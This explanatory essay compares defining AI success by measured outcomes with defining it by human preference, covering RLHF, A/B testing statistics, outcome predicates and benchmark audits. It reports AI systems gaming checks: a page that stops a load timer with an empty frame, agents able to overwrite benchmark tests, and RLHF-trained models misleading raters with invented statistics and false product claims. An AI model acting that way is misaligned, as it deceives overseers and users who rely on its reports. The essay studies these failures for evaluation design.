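# Judging AI Success by Measured Outcomes or by Human Preference

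## How people decide whether an AI system did its job

People judge an AI system's work in two broad ways. In one, somebody looks at what the system produced, such as an answer, a plan or a piece of code, and says whether it is good. In the other, the people in charge choose something they can measure, such as an error rate or a waiting time, set a target for it, let the system act, and then check the result. Most organisations do some of both. When the two judgments disagree, the overseer (the person or organisation that the system works for and that answers for what it does) has to decide which one defines success. If developers then train the system on that definition, the decision also affects what the system learns to do.

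### One change, two verdicts

Suppose the owner of an online shop gives an AI agent access to the code for a slow checkout page and asks it to make the page faster. An agent here is a language model that repeatedly reads files, runs commands, edits code, and uses the results to choose its next step. The agent finds that the page fetches shipping prices from a delivery company every time it loads, so it adds a cache, which keeps each price in the shop server's memory for reuse.

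Two engineers read the change and approve it. It is short and tidy, the repeated request looked obviously wasteful, and either of them would have done the same. The shop then runs the new code for a week and times every page load. The owner wanted the page to load within two seconds all week, but the share of loads that meet this target falls from 88% before the change to 87% after it. Nearly every customer types in a new address, so the server rarely reuses a stored price, and storing the prices takes up memory, which slows the server during the evening rush.

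The shop is invented, and its engineers weren't careless. The change failed because of a fact about customers that wasn't in the code. Conversely, an ugly patch that no engineer would approve might halve the load time. Measuring load time also leaves some errors undetected, such as a cache that charges a customer last month's shipping price, which a careful reader of the code might spot in a minute.

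People can't always tell how fast a program will run by reading its source code. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) is a set of 32 tasks in which agents speed up programs, most of them scientific. One program, the molecular simulator GROMACS, ran at between 0.29 and 2.12 times its normal speed with the same source code, depending only on its build and runtime settings.

Yet maintainers rely heavily on reading when they decide whether to accept such changes. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,130 pull requests (proposed changes that maintainers review before merging) by AI agents and 1,130 by people, all meant to make open-source software faster. Maintainers merged 54.4% of the agents' requests and 73.3% of the people's. Around four in five requests in each group offered some evidence that the change worked. Of those,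 51.4% of the agents' requests relied mainly on reasoning from the code and 46.1% on a benchmark, compared with 39.3% and 57.2% of the people's. By the second quarter of 2026, the agents had caught up on benchmarks. In both groups, only about half of the requests with evidence gave a number for performance. Of 96 caching or buffering changes that reported a gain in speed or data traffic, 17 also reported how much extra memory the change used, which was the problem that hurt the shop. Peng and colleagues did not run the code, so their merge rates show which changes maintainers accepted but not which ones made software faster.

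### The practices behind each kind of verdict

A preference judgement is a rating of a single AI output, such as four out of five, or a choice between outputs, such as the better of two. The engineers' approval is the simplest form, since they can only approve or not.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, turns such judgements into a training method. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2026), describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's choices between pairs of answers and use them to fit a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score r. They usually assume that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so equal scores mean a 50% chance and a lead of two points means about 88%. In the last step, the first model generates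 answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The scores in this step only approximate human preferences, because they come from the reward model. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for this method, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the last step.

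Developers can also ask a language model to score the output directly against a list of criteria. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that these judges can handle open-ended work that a fixed rule would mishandle. It warns that scores can vary from run to run and that developers need to calibrate the judge against human experts. In one study, *A/B Agent* (2026), a language model scored proposed product strategies, and its overall score correlated at 0.668 with how the strategies did in live tests. That is far better than guessing, but it leaves more than half of the variation in the live results unexplained (0.668 squared is about 0.45).

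A short program can grade the output for some tasks. In Lambert's example, the task is to write a function that returns Fibonacci numbers. The checker runs the code through several tests, including whether the tenth number is 55, and gives a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It usually needs no reward model or rater, though somebody has to write the tests. For the checkout page, such a test could confirm that a basket of three items still adds up to the right total.

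Website operators track production metrics, which are measurements of a system in real use, such as load time, error rate, cost, sales and repeat visits. A service-level objective is a target for one of these metrics over a stated period, such as 95% of checkout loads finishing within two seconds over seven days. If the shop serves 10,000 loads that week, it can meet the target with up to 500 slow ones. Anthropic recommends similar targets in its documentation for developers building on language models. It gives "safe outputs" as an example of a bad criterion. A good one would be that a toxicity filter flags fewer than 10 outputs in 10,000, or that 95% of responses arrive in under 200 milliseconds.

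A service-level objective shows whether the page was fast that week, but not whether the agent's change made it fast, since the week may just have been quiet. To test the change itself, companies run A/B tests, in which they send each visitor at random to the old page or the new one and compare the two groups over the same days. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large for chance to explain comes from the page. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026), a study of a conversational assistant, treats such experiments as the standard for deciding whether a change improves user engagement, but notes that each test uses up traffic, takes several days to give a result, and competes with other tests for limited slots.

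Replaying recorded data is a cheaper substitute for live testing, but it can mislead in a way that more data won't fix. In a live test, what users type next depends on what the model just gave them, whereas recorded prompts stay the same whichever model is being tested. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) proves that replay and live testing converge on different quantities, so they may lead developers to choose different models. In *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*, Konishi and Ushiku (2026) call A/B testing the gold standard but show that it can pick the worse algorithm more often than offline evaluation does. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance. Offline methods score both algorithms on shared data, so the errors in the two scores tend to move together and partly cancel. An A/B test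 uses two separate groups of users, so the errors don't cancel in this way. Konishi and Ushiku propose building the correlation into the A/B test.

### Who reports, and when

Reports on whether an AI system did its job can come from a person or an instrument, and they can be made before or after the consequences of the system's action are known. Sorting them into "subjective" opinions and "objective" numbers does not separate these two differences.

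| | Before the consequences | After the consequences |
|---|---|---|
| A person reports | An expert approves a cake recipe | A diner says how the cake tasted |
| An instrument reports | A static code check passes | A server logs the load times |

The examples of the recipe and the diner come from *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), an essay by the reinforcement-learning researchers Silver and Sutton. They call the expert's approval a "prejudgement" because the expert gives it before anyone knows what the action led to. They call training signals that arise from what happened after the action grounded rewards, whether the signals come from a thermometer or a person with a headache. The diner's report is as subjective as the expert's approval, but it is grounded because the diner has eaten the cake. A static code check, which scans code for known faults without running it, is objective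 but not grounded, because it doesn't measure anything that happened as a result of the code.

Silver and Sutton's case for measured outcomes is mainly about the columns of the table. They argue that raters who judge a strategy in advance can't reward it if they don't see its merit.

Some of the practices are hard to classify. A unit test runs the code and reports a kind of consequence, but on a test machine with no customers. Whether that counts as "after" depends on which consequences the overseer cares about. The test comes close to checking what matters if the shop is worried about a wrong total, but it comes too early if the worry is the evening rush. An agent's own closing message is weaker evidence than a unit test. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of a task from its outcome. An agent may finish by writing that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation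 exists in the airline's database.

A signal that arrives later is not necessarily more sensitive. *SAGE* (2026) describes a drop in the quality of a live job-search service. In one week, a relevance measure based on written policy, of the kind the service computes with a model judge, worsened by 40%. The closest available measure of user reaction, how often users dismissed jobs compared with how often they applied, hardly changed, so anyone monitoring only user behaviour would have missed the fault.

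### Evaluating with a criterion and training on it

The same criterion can be used to evaluate an agent or to train it. An overseer who evaluates an agent against the two-second condition checks its work once or a few times, without changing the agent. In training, the developer has the agent try repeatedly and makes whatever met the condition more likely next time. Lambert describes training with verifiable rewards as hundreds or thousands of passes over the same few problems.

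That repetition makes any flaw in the criterion much more likely to be exploited. Suppose that one attempt in a thousand uses a trick, such as a page that draws an empty frame within two seconds, which stops the timer, and shows the payment form three seconds later. The trick will almost certainly not appear in a single evaluation. In a training run of 100,000 attempts, it would appear about a hundred times even if the agent learned nothing, and the real number would be much higher because each success makes the trick more likely. A criterion that is good enough for checking one agent's work may therefore be a poor one for training.

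In a middle case, developers use the same signals without training the model. They generate many outputs and keep the one that scores best, as Wu (2025) points out in *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of how language models learn from rewards. The criterion then has to be reliable for the highest-scoring of, say, fifty outputs instead of a typical one.

*PERFOPT-Bench* (2026) tests coding agents on speeding up programs that are correct but deliberately slow. Some of the large gains came from shortcuts that exploited the benchmark. The paper concludes that raw speed-up is unsafe as a score, and it requires hidden correctness tests, a verified measurement and an audit of the agent's steps.

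### Where the idea came from

Website operations and online experiments relied on measured results before anyone applied that practice to language models. Training research turned for a time to human preference. In 2017, as Lambert recounts, Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games using people's choices between clips of play, and the same approach later produced InstructGPT and ChatGPT. Checkable answers returned to favour in autumn 2024 with Tülu 3, an openly published training recipe that Lambert worked on and that gave verifiable rewards their name. DeepSeek's R1 model made the method famous a few months later. Those rewards mostly covered mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer immediately. In a 2025 essay, Silver and Sutton proposed going further by training agents on consequences in the world, using signals such as cost, error rates, sales, exam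 results and even likes. Under their proposal, the user states a goal in words, a learned function picks and combines the signals that fit it, and the user's later satisfaction is used to correct that choice.

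## Defining success as a condition on measured outcomes

An overseer who uses signals such as cost, load time and error rate to judge whether an agent has done its job still has to decide how good the numbers must be, whose experience they cover, over what period, and compared with what. An outcome predicate combines those decisions into one condition on measured results, and the work counts as a success if and only if that condition is true.

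### The parts of the condition

Suppose the overseer cares about k metrics. Write mᵢ for the value of metric i over a stated population and time window, bᵢ for its baseline and tᵢ for its threshold. If lower values are better, success S is

S = 1 if mᵢ − bᵢ ≤ tᵢ for every i from 1 to k, and S = 0 otherwise.

The inequality turns round for metrics such as sales, where higher is better, and the baseline is zero when the overseer wants an absolute standard. For the checkout page, the owner might require both of these:

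- On each of seven days, the 95th-percentile load time is at or below 2.0 seconds, meaning that at least 95% of that day's loads finish within two seconds.
- The error rate is no more than 0.1 percentage points above the rate in a control group of visitors who still get the old page.

The limit on errors is a guardrail condition. The owner will accept a faster page with about as many errors as before, but not one that fails noticeably more often.

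Whether a system meets its target can depend on the time window. Suppose the shop has 10,000 loads in a week, with 300 slow ones on Saturday and 30 on each of the other six days. The total of 480 slow loads is within the weekly limit of 500, but the daily condition fails on Saturday because about a fifth of that day's loads were slow.

The choice of tasks can also change the measured success rate. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on simulated business workflows. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 42.6% of a pool of 500 finance tasks, but the pool mixed very different kinds of work. The model succeeded on 162 of 166 release-maintenance tasks, 50 of 167 tasks that combined data from different sources, and 1 of 167 tasks that reconciled receivables. The 42.6% would badly mislead a company that needs its receivables reconciled. Success can also vary this much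 with the appearance and content of the software. *OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025) gave agents simple jobs in simulated apps, such as a calendar and a shop, and varied both. The average success of one small model, Kimi-VL-3B, ranged from 4% to 63%.

Baselines matter when the overseer wants to know what caused a result. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MC-EvoBench*, tested whether agents in the game Minecraft improve with experience. On one group of wood-crafting tasks, agents that had practised related tasks completed 40% of the stages. That might look like learning, except that agents with no practice also completed 40%. (There were only five runs per condition, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed.)

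A condition without a baseline can be true before the agent does anything. One of the Minecraft tasks requires at least four oak planks in the inventory, so an agent that starts with four passes in zero steps. An agent that took no actions passed 3.5% of the stages in the core tasks. The shop's load-time condition also lacks a baseline, which is harmless if the owner only wants a fast page. If the owner is deciding whether to give the agent more work, that condition needs a control group too.

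The predicate also needs a rule for missing data. Song and colleagues count a missing inventory record as zero, which is safe for tasks that require a minimum number of items, because the agent then fails. The same rule would be dangerous for the shop's guardrail, because if the error log stopped working, the error rate would be counted as zero and the condition would pass.

### A pass mark compared with a score

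Under the shop's predicate, pages that load in 0.6 and 1.9 seconds are equally successful, and a page that takes 2.01 seconds fails just as one that takes nine seconds does. By contrast, an agent that maximises a score can always gain by raising it further. This difference matters most when developers train the agent on the metric.

A score that combines several metrics also needs exchange rates. The owner would have to decide how many failed payments a tenth of a second is worth. With a predicate, no amount of speed makes up for breaking the limit on errors. The predicate still implies an exchange rate, because the owner has in effect agreed to let the error rate rise by up to 0.1 percentage points without penalty. If the shop compares each new change with the previous version, ten accepted changes could add one percentage point, doubling an error rate of 1% without any single change breaking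 the rule. Comparing every change with the same fixed version prevents this.

In *ScienceClaw*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) study agents that do computational research and revise their own tools and instructions. They use a predicate to decide whether a research task is solved. It holds only if the agent stays within budget, the result meets the task's acceptance rule, and every hard constraint is met, such as consistent units and reproducibility. They use a score to choose between versions of the system's own program. Among the versions that meet the constraints, the system picks the one with the highest success rate on separate tasks, and adopts it only if it beats the current version. The shop's owner would also need a further measure to choose between two patches that both pass, because the predicate can't rank them.

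A true-or-false verdict hides more when it combines more conditions. In SkillHorizon, a task succeeds only if the agent meets every local goal and some requirements for the task as a whole. In the factory tasks, for instance, each order needs the right quantity of goods that pass quality checks, and the whole task also requires that the final orders go out and that the material and equipment checks hold. On the finance tasks, the share of local goals that GPT-5.6 Sol completed fell from 93.7% at the smallest workloads to 85.8% at the largest, while its rate of whole-task success fell from 66.7% to zero. A manager who saw only the partial score would think that the model was coping well with the largest workloads.

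Relying on the success rate alone can also be a mistake. Gemini 3.8 Flash, too, had a success rate of zero on the largest field-maintenance tasks, but it completed only 4.6% of the local goals. An engineer trying to improve the two systems would need to know that one had nearly finished while the other had barely started. It therefore makes sense to use the predicate to accept or reject work and the partial scores to diagnose failures.

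### How much traffic the shop needs

The limit of 0.1 percentage points is easy to write down and surprisingly hard to check. Suppose that 1% of requests fail on the old page, and the owner sends n requests to the old page and n to the new one. If the agent's change makes no difference, the gap between the two measured error rates will still vary by chance, with a standard error of

√(2 × 0.01 × 0.99 / n).

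The owner wants to limit two kinds of mistake. A one-sided significance level of 5% means that a change which really adds 0.1 points gets accepted at most 5% of the time. To achieve this, the owner accepts the change only if the measured gap is at least 1.645 standard errors below the limit. A power of 80% means that a change which really adds nothing gets accepted 80% of the time, and for this the acceptance line has to sit 0.842 standard errors above zero. Both fit only if the whole 0.1 points spans 2.487 standard errors:

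2.487 × √(0.0198 / n) = 0.001

n = 2.487² × 0.0198 / 0.001² ≈ 122,000.

That is about 245,000 requests for the two groups together. If every page load is one request, the shop with 10,000 loads a week would need about 24 weeks. Requests from the same customer tend to fail together, so the test would actually need more requests than this.

Comparing the raw error rates after one week, without a statistical test, would often mislead the owner. With 5,000 requests in each group, each page would produce about 50 errors, and the limit would allow the new page five more than the old one. But the difference between two such counts has a standard deviation of about ten, so a harmless change would break the limit roughly three times in ten, and a change that added 0.2 percentage points to the error rate would pass about as often.

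The number of requests needed is inversely proportional to the square of the limit, so a limit five times as wide needs a twenty-fifth of the traffic. A limit of 0.5 percentage points would take about 4,900 requests per group, or roughly a week. A shop of this size can therefore find out within a week whether errors have risen from 1% to 1.5%, but not whether they have risen to 1.1%. An owner who cares about the smaller rise needs other evidence, such as test orders or a careful reading of the code.

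Checking the load time is easier because the server can time every load, so Tuesday's 95th percentile has no sampling error. Uncertainty arises only if the owner uses these measurements to predict future load times.

Adding conditions also makes a predicate reject more good changes. Suppose a predicate has five independent conditions, and each wrongly fails a good change 5% of the time. The chance that a good change passes all five is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so the predicate rejects about 23% of good changes. With ten conditions it would reject 40%. At the 80% power used above, each condition wrongly fails a harmless change 20% of the time, so five conditions would reject 67% of harmless changes.

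These figures assume that the conditions fail independently, but often they don't. One overloaded server can raise both load times and errors, for example, and the combined rate of wrong rejections is then usually lower. In the five-condition case, the combined rate can't exceed 25%. To bring it down to 5% under independence, the owner would have to set each condition to wrongly reject a good change only about 1% of the time. For the error rate, that would take about 311,000 requests per group instead of 122,000. A longer list of guardrails protects the shop from more kinds of harm, but the owner then needs more traffic or a longer test, or has to accept rejecting more good changes.

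### Checking the final state of an environment

Researchers who test agents in simulated environments can avoid much of this because they control the environment and can inspect all of it. Many of their benchmarks define success as a condition on the environment's state when the agent finishes.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is an early and widely used example. An agent plays a customer-service worker for a shop or an airline, with access to a database and a written policy, while a language model plays the customer. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If the agent can do only the return or only the exchange, the customer wants whichever saves more money, but also wants to hear both amounts. The agent succeeds if the return of the bottle is the only change to the database and the agent's messages contain the figures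 54.04 and 41.64, however it phrases the rest of the conversation.

Grading by final state works only if each task has exactly one right final state. To ensure this, Yao and colleagues ran each shop task more than 40 times with an agent and inspected the tasks on which it rarely or never succeeded. They used human judgement to write the success condition so that they wouldn't need it to grade each attempt.

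They also measured reliability with a stricter condition, that the agent succeed in all of k separate attempts at a task. A GPT-4o agent succeeded on about 61% of the shop tasks in a single attempt and on about 25% in all of eight. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, the figure for eight attempts would be about 2%. The agent must have succeeded almost every time on some tasks and rarely on others, and multiplying the average success rate by itself gives too low an estimate when success depends this much on the task.

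A check on the final state does not test how the agent reached it. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent might return the bottle without asking the customer to confirm, which breaks the shop's policy but leaves the database as it should be. Passing is therefore necessary for success but may not be sufficient. The benchmark supports extra checks on the agent's actions and messages, but *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) notes that the main score leaves them out for most tasks. ToolSandbox, a similar benchmark, also checks intermediate milestones and forbidden events, according to the comparison in *When Interfaces Speak* (2026). Listing "returned an item before the customer agreed" as a forbidden event would catch the unconfirmed return.

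Some checks cover only the change that the user asked for. In the Minecraft task with the oak planks, for example, the evaluator counts only planks. Ullrich and colleagues warn that agents can pass such checks while doing harm. Their example is an agent that buys the flight the user wanted but also sends the user's credit-card details to a third party. Likewise, an agent could make the checkout page faster by removing the fraud check, and a predicate that measured only load time would record a success.

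To avoid this, OpenApps compares the complete state of its apps with a target state. If the user asks the agent to add milk to a to-do list, the agent fails if it adds the milk and also deletes a calendar entry. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) likewise advises benchmark designers to check parts of the environment that the agent should not change.

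Even a complete comparison covers only what the environment records. It would miss card details sent to an outside website unless the environment also logged outgoing traffic. In a live shop, orders arrive all day, so nobody can write down in advance what the whole database should look like a week later. The owner has to rely instead on guardrail conditions, which catch only the kinds of harm that somebody thought to list.

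### How often written conditions are wrong

People make mistakes when they write these conditions. The most detailed evidence comes from two audits that OpenAI published in 2026 of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, benchmarks that companies have widely used to compare coding agents. Each task in SWE-bench Verified pairs a real problem from an open-source project with the change its developers made to fix it. An agent's fix succeeds if it passes the tests that failed before the developers' change and doesn't break the tests that already passed, which in effect serve as a guardrail. SWE-bench Pro applies the same idea to longer tasks.

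OpenAI covers the older set in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and the newer one in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the audited set | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks that engineers reviewed | 138 | 286 |
| How OpenAI chose them | Its o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 runs | An automated filter flagged them |
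| Engineers per task | At least 6 | 5 |
| Faulty tasks | 59.4% of those reviewed | 249 according to the engineers, 200 according to AI agents and a researcher |
| Share of the whole set | About 16% | 34.1% or 27.4% |

The most common fault in SWE-bench Verified, affecting 35.5% of the reviewed tasks, was a test that required a detail the task never mentioned. In one case, the tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the description, so a correct fix that uses a different name fails immediately. Another 18.8% had tests for features the description didn't mention. One task describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three bugs. Agents often fixed the described bug and then failed the tests for the other two.

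The audit of SWE-bench Pro found these faults again, along with misleading instructions and tests that covered too little. The engineers flagged insufficient coverage in 9.4% of all tasks, more than twice the 4.1% that the AI-assisted review found. The gap is worrying because tests that let incomplete work pass are hard to notice, since nobody complains about passing.

Both audits are limited by how OpenAI chose the tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, engineers looked only at tasks that a strong model tended to fail, which helps find conditions that reject correct work but is a poor way to find conditions that accept bad work. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that found agents had passed 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without a correct fix. The audit's figure of 16% for the whole set is also a minimum, because it assumes that none of the other 362 tasks has a fault. For SWE-bench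 Pro, people reviewed only the 286 tasks that the filter flagged, so both totals omit any faults it missed among the other 445.

The scores on SWE-bench Pro give a rough check on OpenAI's numbers. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, so if about 30% of the tasks are faulty, at least 10% must be both faulty and passed. Some of those passes may come from tests that check too little, and others from models that had already seen the answer in their training data. In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI describes 31 nearly impossible tasks that its GPT-5.2 model solved. In one, the model's reasoning shows that it remembered a parameter from the release notes of the finished software, which the tests required but the task description didn't mention. When a success condition requires details that the task description omits, meeting it can be evidence of memorisation instead of skill.

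OpenAI also has an interest in the result, since its own models compete on these benchmarks and faulty tests give it an excuse for their failures. It used its own agents for part of the review, but it published worked examples that anyone can check, and the engineers found more faults than the agents did. The benchmark's history may be more informative than any single percentage. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and keeping 500 that seemed sound. At least 82 of those were later found to be faulty. OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark.

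Researchers outside OpenAI have found similar problems. Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular agent benchmarks and found that in seven of them, a passing result didn't reliably mean that the agent had done the task. In τ-bench, 38% of the airline tasks are deliberately impossible, and the right response is to leave the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing and sends empty replies passes all of these tasks, so it scores 38% overall, higher than the GPT-4o agent's 35%.

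### Too strict, too loose, or noisy

A verdict can be wrong because the success condition is too strict or too lenient, or because there is too little data to test a sound condition. These problems have different remedies, so it helps to know which one caused the error.

A condition is too strict if it rejects work that the overseer would be happy with. The shop's predicate would be too strict if it required *every* load to finish within two seconds, because a few customers always have a bad connection. A condition can also become too strict over time. In OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a computer, Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 web-browser tasks had broken because the websites had changed since the benchmark's designers wrote the checks. This lowered one agent's measured success on those 46 tasks by 28 percentage points.

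A condition is too loose if it accepts work that the overseer would reject. KernelBench tests whether agents can write fast, correct code for graphics processors. The benchmark ran each program on random numbers but never varied the shape of the data, and Zhu and colleagues estimate that this overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. SWE-Lancer, another coding benchmark, gave agents write access to the files that contained its tests, so an agent could replace the tests with one that always passes and score 100% without solving anything.

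The shop's one-week comparison of error rates uses the limit the owner wants, but the data are noisy, so the verdict depends partly on luck. Small benchmarks have the same weakness. When Liu and colleagues drew repeated samples of 50 from the 500 finance tasks, the middle 90% of the measured success rates ran from 36% to 48%. With samples of 300, the range narrowed to between 41.0% and 44.3%. Success rates on fresh tasks would vary more, since these samples all came from the same 500 results.

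Trial runs with a known answer can distinguish these cases. If a solution that everyone agrees is correct keeps failing, the condition is too strict. Zhu and colleagues recommend including an automatic solver for this purpose. If an agent that does nothing passes a task that requires work, the condition is too loose. To measure the noise, the shop can show the old page to both groups and count how often errors still exceed the limit.

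More data helps only with noise. If the timer stops when the page draws an empty frame, a million page loads will give a precise measurement of the wrong thing. Widening the limit doesn't solve the problem of noise, because it rejects fewer harmless changes but also lets more harmful ones through. The owner who can't wait 24 weeks must therefore either knowingly accept a wider limit or find another way to look for errors.

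## Why measured consequences may be better evidence than opinions

People who write conditions on measured results often get them wrong, so an overseer needs a reason to prefer such a condition to asking people what they think of the work. The usual argument has four premises:

1. Overseers mostly want results, such as a faster page, and care about an agent's actions because of what they lead to.
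2. Raters usually judge an action before its results exist.
3. These judgements in advance are systematically wrong.
4. Instruments record the results more accurately than people predict or remember them.

If all four hold, the overseer should define success by measured results.

Asking more people can cancel out random mistakes, but not systematic ones. If each rater is right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of nine is right about 73% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. But if all the raters share a false belief, a hundred of them do no better than one. Both engineers at the online shop approved the cache because the repeated request looked wasteful, and a third engineer would probably have agreed with them.

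The argument also depends on how measurements compare with opinions. If the shop's owner has 50 candidate patches and keeps the one that scores highest on some signal, and the signal and the patches' true value to the owner are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the chosen patch will on average be 2.25ρ standard deviations better than a typical one. An expert rating with a correlation of 0.67, which is roughly how well the language model's scores in *A/B Agent* matched live results, would give a gain of 1.5 standard deviations. For a measurement to work well, the recorded number must match the real result, and the result must match what the owner cares about. If recording errors are unrelated to anything else, the measurement's overall correlation is the product of the correlations for these two steps. When both are 0.95, the gain is 2.0. When the recording correlation is 0.95 but the result's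 correlation with what the owner wants is only 0.6, the gain falls to 1.3, which is less than the expert rating would give.

### The ceiling on what raters can appreciate

Silver and Sutton claim that rewarding an agent based on how people judge its actions before seeing the results usually caps its performance, because the agent can't discover strategies that those people underrate.

The ceiling comes from the training process. Suppose the agent occasionally writes an ugly patch that would halve the load time. If the reward is the engineers' opinion, the patch gets a low score and training makes such patches rarer, possibly before anyone has run one. Rewarding measured load time instead gives even a single lucky attempt a high score, so training makes similar attempts more common.

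Their evidence comes mostly from games and mathematics. AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, found strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play. AlphaProof started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs. In both cases, though, the measured result is exactly what the developers wanted. A chess program only has to win, even if its moves are strange. Speed is a less complete measure of a checkout page, because a fast page can still be bad in other ways.

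The claim is also too strong in places. Silver and Sutton write that agents trained on human judgement "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge", but people can often recognise good work that they couldn't have produced. A casual chess player who would never find a forced mate in five moves can follow one on the board and see that it works. So these agents are limited by what raters can recognise, which is often well beyond what the raters can do themselves. The limit will be tightest where an action can be judged only by its consequences, as with a cache whose value depends on how customers behave.

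Silver and Sutton count people's reports as grounded if they come after the effects, so they object only to the timing of human judgement. They would accept an overseer asking customers a week later whether checkout had been quick. Anyone who wants to replace those customers with a timer would also need to show that instruments are more accurate than people, which the ceiling argument doesn't do.

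### Experiments on raters' errors

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human approval improves a model's work or only makes people approve of it more often. They used two small models. One chose between two answers to questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs. Both tasks had a correct answer that the raters couldn't see. Several people working without a time limit had determined the correct answers to the passage questions. A program counted as correct if it passed all of its tests, which averaged 34 per program.

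Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
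| Questions, reward model built for this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model built on general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers, for example by inventing statistics, and at writing tangled programs that passed the few tests a student was likely to try.

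Wen and colleagues also trained the models with correctness as the reward, which is the closest they came to comparing results with opinions directly. Correctness improved, and raters approved wrong outputs much less often than after ordinary RLHF, but overall approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the passage task, the reward depended only on the chosen answer, so the model's explanations stayed unconvincing and raters often said they were unsure. An overseer who rewards only results may therefore get work that is more often right but hard to check.

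The result for programs is weaker evidence for measurement than it seems. Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed its two easiest tests, which resembled how the students checked programs. This automatic measurement led to misleading programs because it checked too little.

The question-answering experiment also has serious problems. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions were impossible to answer from what remained. The reward model didn't see the passage at all. A model trained under these conditions can't learn to answer correctly, though it can learn to sound convincing. When they reran the original code, the trained model chose the same answer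 letter about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then supplied the full passages and switched to a newer model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, along with the reward. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They tested only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the study with human raters. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but doubt only that this experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF.

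The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what RLHF normally does to a model. It is better evidence about raters, since real people with the passage in front of them approved most of the wrong answers when the arguments were persuasive. But they made those mistakes because they had only three minutes with a long text, not because the results hadn't happened yet. More time or better tools might have helped them as much as waiting for the consequences.

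Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested the effect of timing more directly. Their chatbot advised shoppers who wanted a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television. The chatbot could see every product's features, but the shopper couldn't. In one version of the training, a judge compared two conversations as soon as they ended. In the other, the judge first learned some of what happened next, such as whether the shopper bought a product with the required feature. To keep the cost down, Liang and colleagues used a large language model to play the shoppers, simulate the outcomes and judge the conversations.

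They scored the true value of each conversation separately. A conversation scored 0 if the shopper bought nothing and −1 if the shopper bought a product without the required feature. If the product was suitable, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable choice scored 1. When the judge gave immediate feedback, its satisfaction ratings rose during training while the true value fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

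Liang and colleagues then tried both chatbots on 200 people, again with simulated purchases:

| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

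People who rated the two chatbots immediately would have called them equally good. This is the best evidence in the section for waiting, because the two versions differed mainly in the information the judge had when it gave feedback. But the design favours the later judge, which was shown whether the product met the requirement, and that is most of what the score for true value counts. A real buyer might need months to discover that the television was a poor choice, and might never learn that a cheaper one was available.

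The experiment also shows only that later opinions can be better than earlier ones. The improved chatbot learned from a judge's preferences rather than from an instrument's measurements, so an overseer could accept everything Liang and colleagues found and still rely on ratings collected late enough.

### How often product teams are right

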